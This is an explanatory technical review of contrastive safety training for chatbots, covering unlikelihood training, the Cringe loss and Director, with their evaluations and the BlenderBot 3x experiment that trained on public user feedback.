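# Contrastive safety training for dialogue models: learning from good and bad responses, and the cost of the data

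## What is contrastive safety training, and does it need pairs?

Contrastive safety training is a group of methods for making a dialogue model (a language model that holds conversations) less likely to produce insulting, dangerous or otherwise harmful replies. Developers train the model on both positive responses, which it should give, and negative responses, which it should not, whereas ordinary training uses only positive text. They adjust the model until it is more likely to produce the positive responses than the negative ones.

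Contrastive safety training does not require pairs. Some methods, including the Cringe loss of 2022, can use single responses labeled good or bad. Others, including direct preference optimization (DPO), need two responses to the same conversation. The second response adds information, but a person or another model has to supply it.

### Next-token training

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its input is the context, meaning the conversation so far, together with whatever part of the response it has already written. For every token i in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score sᵢ, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

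p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Probabilities always sum to one, so when one token's probability rises, the total for the others must fall.

During training, the text itself supplies the right answer at each position. For a context x and a response of T tokens y₁ … y_T, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

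L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The next token in the training text adds 0.41 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 67%, and 2.41 if the model gave it 9%. Each training step changes the model's weights to lower the loss, which raises the probability of whatever the text contains, including cruel replies as well as kind ones.

### What human conversation teaches

Much of the conversation available for training comes from the public internet, where toxic remarks very often draw toxic replies, as Adolphs, Gao and colleagues noted in *The Cringe Loss* (2022). A subtler problem is that people often agree with offensive comments. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers label 2,000 Reddit threads and found that 42% of human replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. One possible reason is that users who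 disagree with an offensive comment tend not to reply. The crowdworkers often disagreed about which replies agreed with which comments, but an automatic count over 5 million threads showed a similar gap. Two models of the time, DialoGPT and GPT-3, had learned this tendency, and both were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

Filtering abuse out of the training text made DialoGPT swear less but did not stop it from producing offensive replies. Its developers had dropped threads that contained offensive phrases, and only about 3% of the model's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of the offensive replies from Reddit users.

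In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) filtered more thoroughly, using a safety classifier (a model that labels text safe or unsafe) to remove about 30% of a Reddit training set. The share of replies that a classifier flagged as unsafe fell from 15.9% to 5.8%. But they warned that a model trained without any examples of abuse may not respond to it well and may copy it, since dialogue models often repeat words from their input.

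Another of their comparisons supports the worry. Extra training on polite, crowdsourced conversations roughly halved a larger chatbot's rate of flagged replies to Reddit comments, from 19.3% to 10.0%. But it did not make the model safer in conversations where people had deliberately tried to provoke a chatbot. Human judges accepted 55.0% of its replies in that test, compared with 57.2% for the version without the extra training.

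Newer work suggests that filtering out toxic text can interfere with later safety training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Before any safety training, a model with 10% toxic text was more toxic than one with none, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a 100-point scale. After DPO, the order reversed, with scores of 27.5 with the toxic text and 38.9 without it. When the later training used only positive examples, the toxic text helped much less (37.6 with it, 39.3 without). They argue that a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it with less damage to everything else. The best proportion may well differ for other model sizes and sources of toxic text.

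Filtering seems to work for some purposes, such as keeping a model from knowing something. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text about biological threats gave lasting protection, but that filtering has not given the same protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also filtered, but they replaced the removed text with harmful web pages rewritten to explain the harm and invented dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and they tagged unsafe passages. Together, these measures cut the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful response, from 38.8% to 8.4%.

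### Three kinds of data

Suppose a user writes, "My brother failed his driving test again. He's such an idiot." Here are three possible responses:

- A: "Ha, he sounds like a total idiot."
- B: "That must be frustrating. Does he know what went wrong?"
- C: "He's probably just a bit slow."

A is an insult, B is fine, and C is a milder insult. Developers can turn them into training data in three ways.

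| Kind of data | What the developer records | What the model can learn | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | A is bad | Make A less likely here | What to say instead |
| Matched pair | B is good, A is bad | Make B likelier and A less likely here | Other good responses, and how bad A is |
| Preference pair | C is better than A | Make C likelier relative to A | Whether C is acceptable at all |

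A dataset with binary labels normally includes good responses too, but they may come from other conversations. If the good example is a friendly question about somebody's new puppy, a model trained on it and response A could learn to avoid insults, or it could learn to avoid the topics of brothers and driving tests. A matched pair makes the second outcome less likely because both responses share the same context. Even then, the label applies to the whole response and doesn't identify "idiot" as the offending word.

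The preference pair looks much like the matched pair, but it only ranks its two responses. As Adolphs and colleagues point out, none of the responses in a ranking is necessarily one that the model should give. In this example, the model learns to prefer the gentler insult. Both responses can also be safe, as when a judge prefers B to an equally polite but duller reply, and then the pair teaches the model nothing about safety.

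A developer can split a matched pair into two responses with binary labels, or record it as a preference for the good response over the bad one. To turn a preference pair into a matched pair, the developer first has to check that the preferred response is good and the other is bad.

### Learning from bad responses before 2022

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, started with a trained dialogue model and 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid". They used a search algorithm to look for inputs that made the model give one of these sentences a high probability, above a set threshold. When it found one, they trained the model to lower the log-probability of the malicious sentence after that input, then took a normal training step on an exchange from the original data so that the model could still converse. They repeated both steps until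 the sentence's probability fell below the threshold.

On a dataset of technical support chats, the share of malicious sentences that the search could trigger fell from 16.4% to zero. On a separate list of similar sentences not used in training, the share fell from 12.6% to 2%, and to zero when the training list also included paraphrases. On film subtitles, the share for the separate list fell from 36.6% to 12.2%, or to 6% with paraphrases. So the method generalized beyond the sentences used in training, though not completely.

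Most of the words in an insult are harmless, but the penalty also lowered the probability of common words such as "you" and "are", sometimes even in normal conversation. He and Glass therefore exempted the most frequent words, so in "I hate you" the penalty applied only to "hate".

In the same year Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a different penalty. They were after dull and repetitive text, not unsafe text. Their method adds a term to the usual loss for each unwanted token c:

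− log(1 − p(c))

Unlikelihood training penalizes a token by 1.09 when its probability is 67% but by only 0.09 when it is 9%, so the pressure fades as the token becomes less likely. Negative training minimizes the token's log-probability, which keeps falling without limit as the probability nears zero, so its stopping rule is important. Unlikelihood training, applied to both single tokens and whole generated passages, cut the share of repeated four-word sequences in the model's text from 44.2% to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text.

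Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, then applied the method to dialogue, partly to stop chatbots from contradicting themselves. They used the normal loss on a set of coherent responses and the unlikelihood penalty on a set of contradictory ones. They noted that the two sets did not need to share any contexts, so the method does not require a good and a bad response to the same context.

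Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of a bad token without specifying where that probability should go, a weakness that pairs might be expected to help with. Welleck and colleagues' analysis shows that, when the penalty has the same weight as the normal loss and the bad token's probability is above 50%, training raises the probability of every other token. In the driving-test example, pushing down "idiot" could raise "moron", or some word that makes no sense there. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, identified this effect as one reason the token-level version performs poorly. Their alternative compares each unwanted token directly with the correct one. That suits repetition, where the training text supplies the correct token. A lone insult labelled "bad" comes with no correct token, and the Cringe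 loss is an attempt to supply a substitute.

### Scoring safety and conversation

The cheapest way to score safety is to collect a model's responses to a set of contexts and count how many a safety classifier flags. Developers can test thousands of responses this way, but any mistakes the classifier makes affect the score. Xu and colleagues warn that a system that uses a classifier to block its own unsafe replies will look perfect if the same classifier grades it, so they recommend using only human judges for such systems. In their human test, three people judged each model's replies to 180 conversations in which earlier users had tried to draw out something offensive.

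Conversation quality needs its own measures. Perplexity, which is calculated from the cross-entropy, is lower when the model predicts human replies better. F1 measures word overlap between the model's response and a human's reply, combining the share of the model's words that appear in the human's reply with the share of the human's words that appear in the model's response. Even good chatbots often have F1 scores below 0.2, because most remarks have many reasonable answers. People can also compare two conversations and choose the chatbot they would rather talk to.

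A safety score is easy to max out if quality isn't measured too. Xu and colleagues replaced unsafe exchanges in the training data with a change of subject, such as "How about we talk about Paddleboarding?" For one small model trained this way, 0.05% of replies to Reddit comments were flagged, compared with 15.9% for the same model without safety measures. But its F1 on friendly conversation was 0.072, less than half the other model's 0.153, because it kept changing the subject there too.

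F1 does not always reveal the problem. In a larger model, the team replaced the change of subject with a canned apology. The model gave that apology in about half of its replies to Reddit comments but in only 1.2% of its replies to friendly conversation, where the team measured F1. Its F1 was 0.189, slightly above the original chatbot's 0.182, but human judges preferred talking to the original by 60% to 40%.

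The classifier score could also mislead about safety. Another large model changed the subject in 97.2% of its replies to Reddit comments, and the classifier flagged 0.1% of the replies. But human judges found only 68.3% of its replies acceptable in conversations meant to provoke it. The model probably changed the subject less reliably when provocations looked different from the comments it had trained on.

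Today's assistants face the same problem with refusals. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model for businesses, describes balancing examples of refusal with examples of helpful compliance, including harmless requests worded like dangerous ones, so that the model does not refuse too much. Developers can also measure both refusal and compliance. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A model that always changed the subject would score 100% on harmful requests and zero on harmless ones.

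## How does Cringe training learn from a response the model should not give?

A negative response doesn't supply the correct tokens, so the Cringe loss takes substitutes from the model's own predictions. For each token in the negative response, it picks another token to which the model gives a high probability in the same position, then trains the model to rank that token above the negative one. Adolphs and colleagues combined this loss with repeated rounds of training on the model's own responses. Cringe is short for "contrastive iterative negative generation".

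### The loss for one token

Training starts from a set of positive responses and a set of negative ones. The model learns from the positive responses in the ordinary way, through the cross-entropy loss. For a negative response, the training program repeats four steps at every token:

1. It runs the model on the context and the part of the response before that token, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
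2. It lists the k tokens with the highest logits, leaving out the negative token. Adolphs and colleagues used k = 5.
3. It draws one token from the list at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. This token stands in for the correct one.
4. It computes a loss from the two logits.

With s⁻ for the logit of the negative token and s⁺ for the logit of the token drawn in step 3, the loss is

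L = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

The loss is the cross-entropy of a model that can choose only between the negative token and its replacement. It is about 0.69 when the two logits are equal and approaches zero as the negative token's logit falls far below the replacement's. When the negative token's logit is far above, the loss is roughly the gap between the two. The calculation reuses logits the model has already computed, so it takes a few extra lines of code and no new model components.

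The full training loss adds the two kinds of example together:

L = L(positive, cross-entropy) + α · L(negative, Cringe)

A larger α puts more weight on avoiding bad responses and less on imitating good ones. The team tried values from 0.5 to 5 in its safety experiments.

### Cringe and unlikelihood on the same insult

The insult in the driving-test example is "Ha, he sounds like a total idiot." If the model has only three candidates for the last word, "idiot" with a logit of 5, "beginner" with 4 and "moron" with 3, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. "Idiot" is the negative token, so the program draws either "beginner" (73% of the time) or "moron" (27%).

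If Cringe training draws "beginner" as the alternative to "idiot", the loss is log(1 + exp(5 − 4)), or about 1.31, where 5 is the logit of "idiot" and 4 is the logit of "beginner". Training then lowers the logit of "idiot" and raises the logit of "beginner" by the same amount, but leaves the logit of "moron" unchanged.

The unlikelihood loss for the same word is about 1.09. Training lowers the logit of "idiot", whose probability is p⁻, and raises the logit of every other token j by an amount proportional to

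pⱼ · p⁻ / (1 − p⁻)

as the derivation in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) shows. Each token therefore gains in proportion to the probability it already has. The table gives the result of one training step of size 1 applied directly to the logits. Real steps are much smaller, and they change weights that all the logits share.

| | "idiot" | "beginner" | "moron" |
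|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before training | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Probability before training | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Change in logit, Cringe | −0.73 | +0.73 | 0 |
| Probability after Cringe | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| Change in logit, unlikelihood | −0.67 | +0.49 | +0.18 |
| Probability after unlikelihood | 40% | 47% | 13% |

"Moron" gains slightly even under Cringe, because the three probabilities must still sum to one.

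The two losses are closely related. The unlikelihood loss for a single token equals log(1 + exp(s⁻ − S)), where S is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits, about 4.31 here. So unlikelihood training compares "idiot" with all the other tokens in the vocabulary combined, while Cringe compares it with one likely alternative.

This matters more in a real vocabulary of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense after "a total" and some of which are insults. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of each unlikely token very little, but when the model is unsure what comes next, these tokens together can receive much of the increase. Cringe with k = 5 raises only tokens that the model ranks among the most likely.

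The two methods also differ in how quickly the pressure on a bad token fades as the token becomes less likely. Under unlikelihood training, the pressure equals the token's probability, so it nearly vanishes for a rare token. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), which uses unlikelihood training to discourage tokens that break a set of formal rules, notes the same fading. Under Cringe, the pressure is p⁻ / (p⁻ + p⁺), where p⁻ is the probability of the bad token and p⁺ is the probability of its replacement. If an insult has a probability of 2% and the replacement has 4%, the pressure is 0.02 with unlikelihood and 0.33 with Cringe. A model can produce many different insults, each fairly unlikely, so the stronger pressure on rare tokens may explain part of Cringe's advantage in the tests below, though no experiment isolates this effect.

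The negative training of He and Glass would push down the same 2% token with a strength of 0.98. Pressure that never fades causes its own problem, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes as the squeezing effect. When training keeps pushing down an output that is already unlikely, the model's most likely output tends to gain probability and the others lose it.

### When the replacement is no better

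In the three-word example, the program draws "moron" 27% of the time. A training step of the same size then raises "moron" from 9% to 29%. Such a small vocabulary exaggerates the danger, but a binary label on a response contains no information about which alternatives are acceptable. With k = 5, Cringe would often raise "moron" if it ranked second among the model's candidates, but never if it ranked tenth.

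Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is already good enough to supply reasonable candidates. They saw improvements with models of 400 million and about 3 billion parameters, but did not fully study how the result depends on the model's quality. The assumption is weakest for the models that most need safety training, because a model that often answers abuse with abuse is likely to have other abusive words among its top candidates.

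Another difficulty is that the loss applies to every token of a negative response, so it treats ordinary words such as "he", "sounds" and "like" the same way as "idiot". He and Glass exempted the most frequent words from their penalty, but the Cringe loss does not. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models to avoid flawed reasoning, warns of a similar problem with unlikelihood training, where penalizing words and punctuation that the model is rightly sure of can destabilize training and damage basic grammar.

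This objection also applies to Cringe. If the model gives "a" a 99% probability after "sounds like", and the program draws a replacement that has a probability of 0.5%, the pressure on "a" is 0.995, close to the maximum of 1. The positive responses have to counteract this by teaching the model to use such words normally, which is one reason to keep them in the training data.

### Why binary labels are enough

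The original method needs only binary labels, not matched pairs, because it compares two tokens and the model supplies one of them. The positive responses can come from different conversations than the negative ones.

*Learn What NOT to Learn* (Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues, 2023) lists Cringe among contrastive methods that require developers to synthesize parallel positive and negative samples, and presents its own method as a way to avoid that work. This is wrong about the 2022 version of Cringe, though a later version, Pairwise Cringe, does use pairs. The alternative method trains one helper model on safe text and another on toxic text, then moves the main model's next-token probabilities toward those of the safe helper and away from those of the toxic one. Like Cringe, it uses a model to supply the side of the comparison that is missing from the data.

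Cringe training can use simple safety data. The data that Adolphs and colleagues used had no matched pairs and often no real context. They followed a set-up from *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022), in which most of the examples were single labelled remarks with no conversation around them. The model that Arora and colleagues were training expected a context and a response, so they used the same remark as both. This worked better than leaving the context empty or using only the examples that had a real conversation.

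### Training on the model's own responses

The labeled remarks in a dataset are mostly things that other people wrote. A model may never have been likely to write them, and it may have bad habits that the dataset does not cover. Adolphs and colleagues therefore add self-generated responses, meaning responses sampled from the model in training:

1. Train the model on the labeled data with the Cringe loss.
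2. Have the trained model respond to the contexts in the original training data.
3. Label each new response good or bad, and add it to the data.
4. Train again on the larger dataset.

People could do the labeling in step 3, but the team used a classifier trained on the original human labels, so the later rounds required no new human work. The team stopped after two rounds.

The extra round can also correct some bad replacements. If the first round teaches the model to write "moron" instead of "idiot", the classifier can label the new response as bad, and "moron" becomes a negative token in the next round. This works only for insults the classifier recognizes.

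### The safety test

The test used BlenderBot, a chatbot with 400 million parameters trained on Reddit conversations. The team trained it further on labeled comments from Wikipedia's editors and on two older safety datasets. The model then replied to toxic Wikipedia comments from a separate test set, and a classifier labeled each reply safe or unsafe. To check that it could still converse, the team measured its F1 on ConvAI2, a set of friendly conversations.

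| Method | Replies classified as safe | F1 in friendly conversation |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, no safety training | 59.4% | 0.159 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 0.154 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 0.155 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 0.153 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 0.165 |
| Sigmoid | 94.7% | 0.165 |
| Director | 95.2% | 0.164 |
| Cringe, one round | 94.5% | 0.165 |
| Cringe, two rounds | 99.9% | 0.166 |

FUDGE, PACER and the reranker add a separate classifier without changing the chatbot's weights. The reranker has the chatbot write several complete replies and picks the one the classifier scores best. FUDGE uses its classifier to choose among likely next tokens, and PACER does the same and then reranks the finished replies. The sigmoid model replaces softmax with an independent score for each token, so raising one token's score does not automatically lower the others.

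Director is the closest rival. It adds a second output to the language model, which estimates, for every possible next token, the probability that the response is acceptable with that token in it. When the model writes, it combines this estimate with the usual next-token probability:

P(token) ∝ P(token as next word) · P(response acceptable)^γ

Director also learns from binary labels. Developers can make it more cautious after training by raising γ, but Arora and colleagues found that conversation quality falls as γ rises. In their tests, Director took about 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the unmodified chatbot and 3.7 for PACER. Unlike Cringe, which changes only the model's weights, Director requires a change to its architecture.

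After one round, Cringe gives 5.5% unsafe replies, compared with 13.3% for unlikelihood training, but it is no better than Director or the sigmoid model. Its lead over those two comes from the second round, which cut unsafe replies to 0.1%. Adolphs and colleagues did not report a second round for the other methods, although Director or unlikelihood training could also have used the extra responses and labels. The table therefore shows that a second round helped Cringe a lot, but not whether the Cringe loss makes better use of that round than another loss would.

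### Checking the safety score

The classifier that scored the replies also labeled the model's own responses between the two rounds. If it regularly mistook some kind of unsafe reply for a safe one, the second round would have rewarded such replies, and the test would then have counted them as successes. The 99.9% figure shows that the model learned to give replies to new comments that this classifier labels safe, though some of those replies may still be unsafe. The figure for one round is less affected by this problem because that round used no labels from the classifier, but the classifier had still learned from the same safety datasets.

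However, satisfying the classifier was not trivial. The reranker reached only 74.6%, even though it used the same classifier that scored the test. A reranker can't select a safe reply when every candidate is unsafe.

In an appendix, Adolphs and colleagues repeat the test with the Perspective API, a separate toxicity-scoring service from Google that played no part in the training. Here are the shares of replies it counted as safe, on the test set and on the validation set (comments that developers use to choose settings):

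| Method | Test set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, no safety training | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Unlikelihood | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| Sigmoid | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Director | 100.0% | 97.7% |
| Cringe, one round | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Cringe, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The improvement over the original chatbot is therefore not just an effect of the team's own classifier. The lead over Director is less certain, since Director did slightly better on the test set and worse on the validation set. Perspective also rated the original chatbot's replies as safer than the other classifier did, which suggests that it missed some that the other classifier flagged.

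Human judges can be much stricter than either tool. Arora and colleagues had people judge replies to toxic Wikipedia comments, 150 from Director and 150 from the original chatbot. The judges found 107 of Director's replies safe (71%) and 54 of the chatbot's (36%), whereas the classifier had rated about 90% and 61% safe on the full test set. So Director's improvement was real, but the classifier rated both models safer than people did. Adolphs and colleagues report no human safety test for Cringe, and its true rate of safe replies could be well below 99.9%.

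The Cringe paper prints three of the model's replies to toxic comments, which are harmless but generic. All three begin with "I'm sorry", and one responds to an obscene remark by asking about pets and saying that the speaker has a cat. The F1 score would not reveal this problem, because the team measured it in friendly conversation. Both Cringe and unlikelihood training tend to favor alternatives that were already likely. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect in training for reasoning, where making errors less likely also reduces the variety of a model's answers. The same effect might contribute to the stock apologies, though three examples are too few to tell.

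An outside comparison was much less favorable. Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Click*, tested several methods on a BlenderBot of similar size, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They sampled 25 replies to each context and counted how often a classifier flagged at least one of them:

| Method | Contexts with at least one toxic reply in 25 |
|---|---|
| Training on safe responses only | 45.0% |
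| Unlikelihood | 45.3% |
| Cringe | 43.7% |
| Director | 16.4% |
| Click | 8.4% |

This measure is strict, because if each reply had an independent 2.3% chance of being toxic, about 44% of contexts would get at least one toxic reply in 25. But the same measure was used for every method, and Cringe barely improved on training with safe responses alone. Of the seven methods compared, Cringe also produced the least fluent replies, judged by their perplexity under a larger model.

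Part of the explanation may be that the Cringe baseline skipped the rounds of training on its own responses. Zheng and colleagues describe it as token-level training on toxic samples and mention no such rounds. Their own method, Click, does train on the model's responses, labeled by the same classifier that scored the test. But Director did far better than Cringe without self-generated responses, so the missing rounds can't be the full explanation. Director's 25 replies to a context were less varied than Cringe's, however, which gives a model fewer chances to fail on this measure. Together, the two comparisons suggest that a single round of Cringe is not reliably better than Director and may do little against deliberate provocation.

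### Contradictions and open conversation

The method can also be used outside safety. In a second experiment, Adolphs and colleagues trained the 400-million-parameter model not to contradict what it had said earlier in a conversation, using responses that people had labeled as contradictory or not. A classifier labeled 79.3% of the original model's replies as free of contradictions, compared with 92.3% after unlikelihood training, 94.7% with Director, 95.3% after one round of Cringe and 96.5% after two. F1 on the test set was 0.184 after either round, compared with 0.174 for Director and 0.180 for the original model. On the validation set, though, the second round improved coherence somewhat but lowered F1. The team says developers can manage this trade-off by changing α or the number of rounds.

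In the third experiment, the labels covered anything a user might like or dislike. The data consisted of about 22,000 conversations between people and chatbots, in which the person labeled each chatbot response good or bad. The team trained a 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot that could search the internet, then compared its replies with human-written ones.

| Method | F1, familiar topics | F1, unseen topics | Perplexity, all test and validation data |
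|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.147 | 0.153 | 10.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.168 | 0.185 | 9.1 |
| Cringe, one round | 0.175 | 0.184 | 9.5 |
| Cringe, two rounds | 0.180 | 0.178 | 10.8 |

The second round improved results on topics that had appeared in training but worsened them on unseen topics, where unlikelihood training did best. Perplexity also rose, with the largest increase on unseen topics, from 9.6 to 11.6. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that the model may have begun to overfit, learning details of the training conversations that did not carry over to new ones. Averaged over all the data, F1 was 0.178 after either round and 0.175 for unlikelihood training, a small difference on a rough measure. A developer who adds a round to make a model safer should therefore also test it on topics outside the training data.

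All three experiments assume that people label responses honestly. Adolphs and colleagues expect at least some users of a public chatbot to be "trolls" who give wrong feedback on purpose, and they warn that a model will inherit the biases of the people who label its responses. They recommend analyzing and cleaning the data before training. Their experiments did not include deliberately false labels, but Meta had to deal with them when it trained a later chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, on public feedback.

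## What happened when a public chatbot learned from its users' feedback?

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website and invited people to rate its replies. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used the conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, with the Cringe loss (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*). The new model conversed better. However, users rarely reported unsafe replies, and paid crowdworkers disagreed with many of the users' reports. In tests on a smaller version of the model, the largest safety gains came from canned responses that the researchers wrote.

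### The public deployment

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and remember facts from earlier in a conversation. Any adult in the United States could use it after agreeing to the terms, and could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The chatbot then apologized and sometimes asked what it could have done better. The researchers did not use the written answers to train BlenderBot 3x, so the only user feedback in its training was the binary labels.

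A safety classifier and a keyword list checked every user message and every planned reply. If either found a problem, the chatbot changed the subject. An earlier model, BlenderBot 2, had used "baked-in" safety, meaning its training data included safe replies to unsafe messages. Shuster and colleagues dropped this approach for BlenderBot 3 because their evaluations suggested that a separate classifier was safer and kept the chatbot engaging. As a result, the unsafe replies in the collected data were mostly ones the classifier had missed.

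Meta released more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu and colleagues analyzed a subset of 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, with about 2.46 million messages from users and 2.76 million from the chatbot. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which gave 167,509 standard conversations and 60,128 adversarial ones. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and at 1%, 106,908 conversations would have counted as adversarial.

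Three crowdworkers judged each message in a sample of about 13,000, and the majority decided:

| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User messages judged good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| User messages judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Chatbot messages judged good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot messages judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |

The chatbot behaved better than its users in both groups, so a model that learned to imitate the users would probably have become worse. The share of hostile users depends on the setting. A small advertising campaign before the launch attracted far fewer adversarial conversations. After the launch and the press coverage that followed, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive.

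### How well users reported unsafe replies

About 31% of users rated at least one message, but users rated only around 4% of the chatbot's messages, with thumbs up and thumbs down about equally common. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (*The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, 2023) watched 40 people use the same chatbot and found a likely reason why users rated so few messages. Participants said they were willing to help research by giving feedback, but they had to interrupt the conversation and think about something else to do it. One said they would not evaluate a chat until it was over.

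Most complaints were about nonsensical or off-topic replies. Users marked 2,272 of the 2.76 million chatbot messages (0.08%) as inappropriate. The crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the chatbot messages in their sample inappropriate. If that sample was representative, about 30,000 messages were inappropriate and users reported fewer than a tenth of them.

User reports also failed to show where inappropriate replies were most common. Crowdworkers found them about four times as often in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, but users reported them at almost the same rate in both (0.104% and 0.099% of messages). People who provoke a chatbot on purpose may see little reason to report the replies they were trying to get. Meta's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), reported that 0.16% of replies were flagged as rude or inappropriate. That figure came from user reports on about 9,200 messages,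 so the true share may have been much higher.

To check the accuracy of the ratings, crowdworkers judged a sample of the messages that users had rated, including every message marked inappropriate:

| User's rating | Judged good by crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| No rating | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
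| Thumbs down, off topic | 38.4% |

The ratings are informative, since crowdworkers approved of liked messages more often than disliked ones. But the crowdworkers considered almost half of the "inappropriate" messages good. Bad-faith ratings can explain only part of this, because the share was 44.0% even in standard conversations, compared with 50.0% in adversarial ones.

The crowdworkers aren't necessarily right either, since people differ about what is offensive. The measured agreement also depends on how researchers count votes. In an earlier check, Shuster and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes, but the researchers counted a message as disliked if at least one of three crowdworkers disliked it. Xu and colleagues used a majority rule and found much lower agreement for every reason on the menu.

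### From ratings to a reward model

Because the ratings were sparse and noisy, the team trained a reward model to predict whether people would call a message good or bad. The model could then label all of the chatbot's messages, including the roughly 96% that users had not rated. The team compared several sources of training data: 94,428 ratings from users, 22,928 labels from crowdworkers, and older safety datasets. The "denoised" ratings in the table leave out users whose ratings often conflicted with a model's predictions.

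| Training data | Accuracy on good and bad messages | Accuracy on safe and unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Denoised user ratings | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworker labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworker labels and denoised user ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworker labels, user ratings and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

A reward model trained on just 1,931 labels from paid crowdworkers reached 82.5% accuracy, higher than one trained on all of the roughly 79,000 user ratings set aside for training. Adding the user ratings to those 1,931 labels raised accuracy to 83.8%. With 7,700 or more crowdworker labels, adding the user ratings changed accuracy by no more than about half a percentage point.

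The comparison favors the crowdworkers somewhat, because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test. The test used only messages that all three crowdworkers agreed on, so accuracy on disputed messages is probably lower.

For the main experiments, the team chose the reward model trained on all three sources. It was 1.7 points less accurate at judging quality than the best version, but more than ten points more accurate at judging safety. Its safety accuracy was 98.2%, but the test used an older dataset of offensive remarks, so its accuracy on real conversations may differ.

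### What the negative responses added

The team tried different ways of using the data with the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3. In the table, the reward score is the percentage measured by the reward model. F1 is the word overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100, with responses that members of the research lab had approved or written. The deployment runs also included the public datasets.

| Training data added | Reward score | F1 |
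|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Public dialogue datasets, with Cringe | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All user messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All chatbot messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Messages rated by users, with Cringe | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Messages labeled by a reward model trained on user ratings, with Cringe | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Positive messages chosen by the full reward model | 90.3% | 16.64 |
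| Positive and negative messages chosen by the full reward model, with Cringe | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

The public datasets did not help, even though they included negative responses. Xu and colleagues suspect the datasets were too different from the conversations on the website. Training the model to imitate the users made it worse, as one would expect from the crowdworkers' judgments.

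Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the reward score slightly but lowered F1. The ratings were much more useful when the team trained a reward model on them, which then labeled the rest of the messages. This produced labels for far more messages and probably reduced the effect of some mistakes in individual ratings.

Adding negative responses to the positive ones barely changed the reward score, from 90.3% to 90.4%, but raised F1 from 16.64 to 17.48. Selecting positive messages instead of using all chatbot messages had raised the reward score by six points but F1 by only 0.01. That higher reward score is unsurprising, because the team used the same reward model to select the messages. F1 does not depend on the reward model, and by that measure nearly all the benefit of the labels came from the negative responses. The evidence is only suggestive, because F1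 is a rough measure and the improvement was less than one point.

In the second round, the reward model labeled the newly trained model's own responses. The results table gives a reward score of 94.5% for this round, but the text gives 90.4%, which is the score after one round. The table is probably correct, since the text describes the second round as the best result and gives the matching F1 of 17.76. The score still calls for some caution because the same reward model labeled the new responses and graded the outcome.

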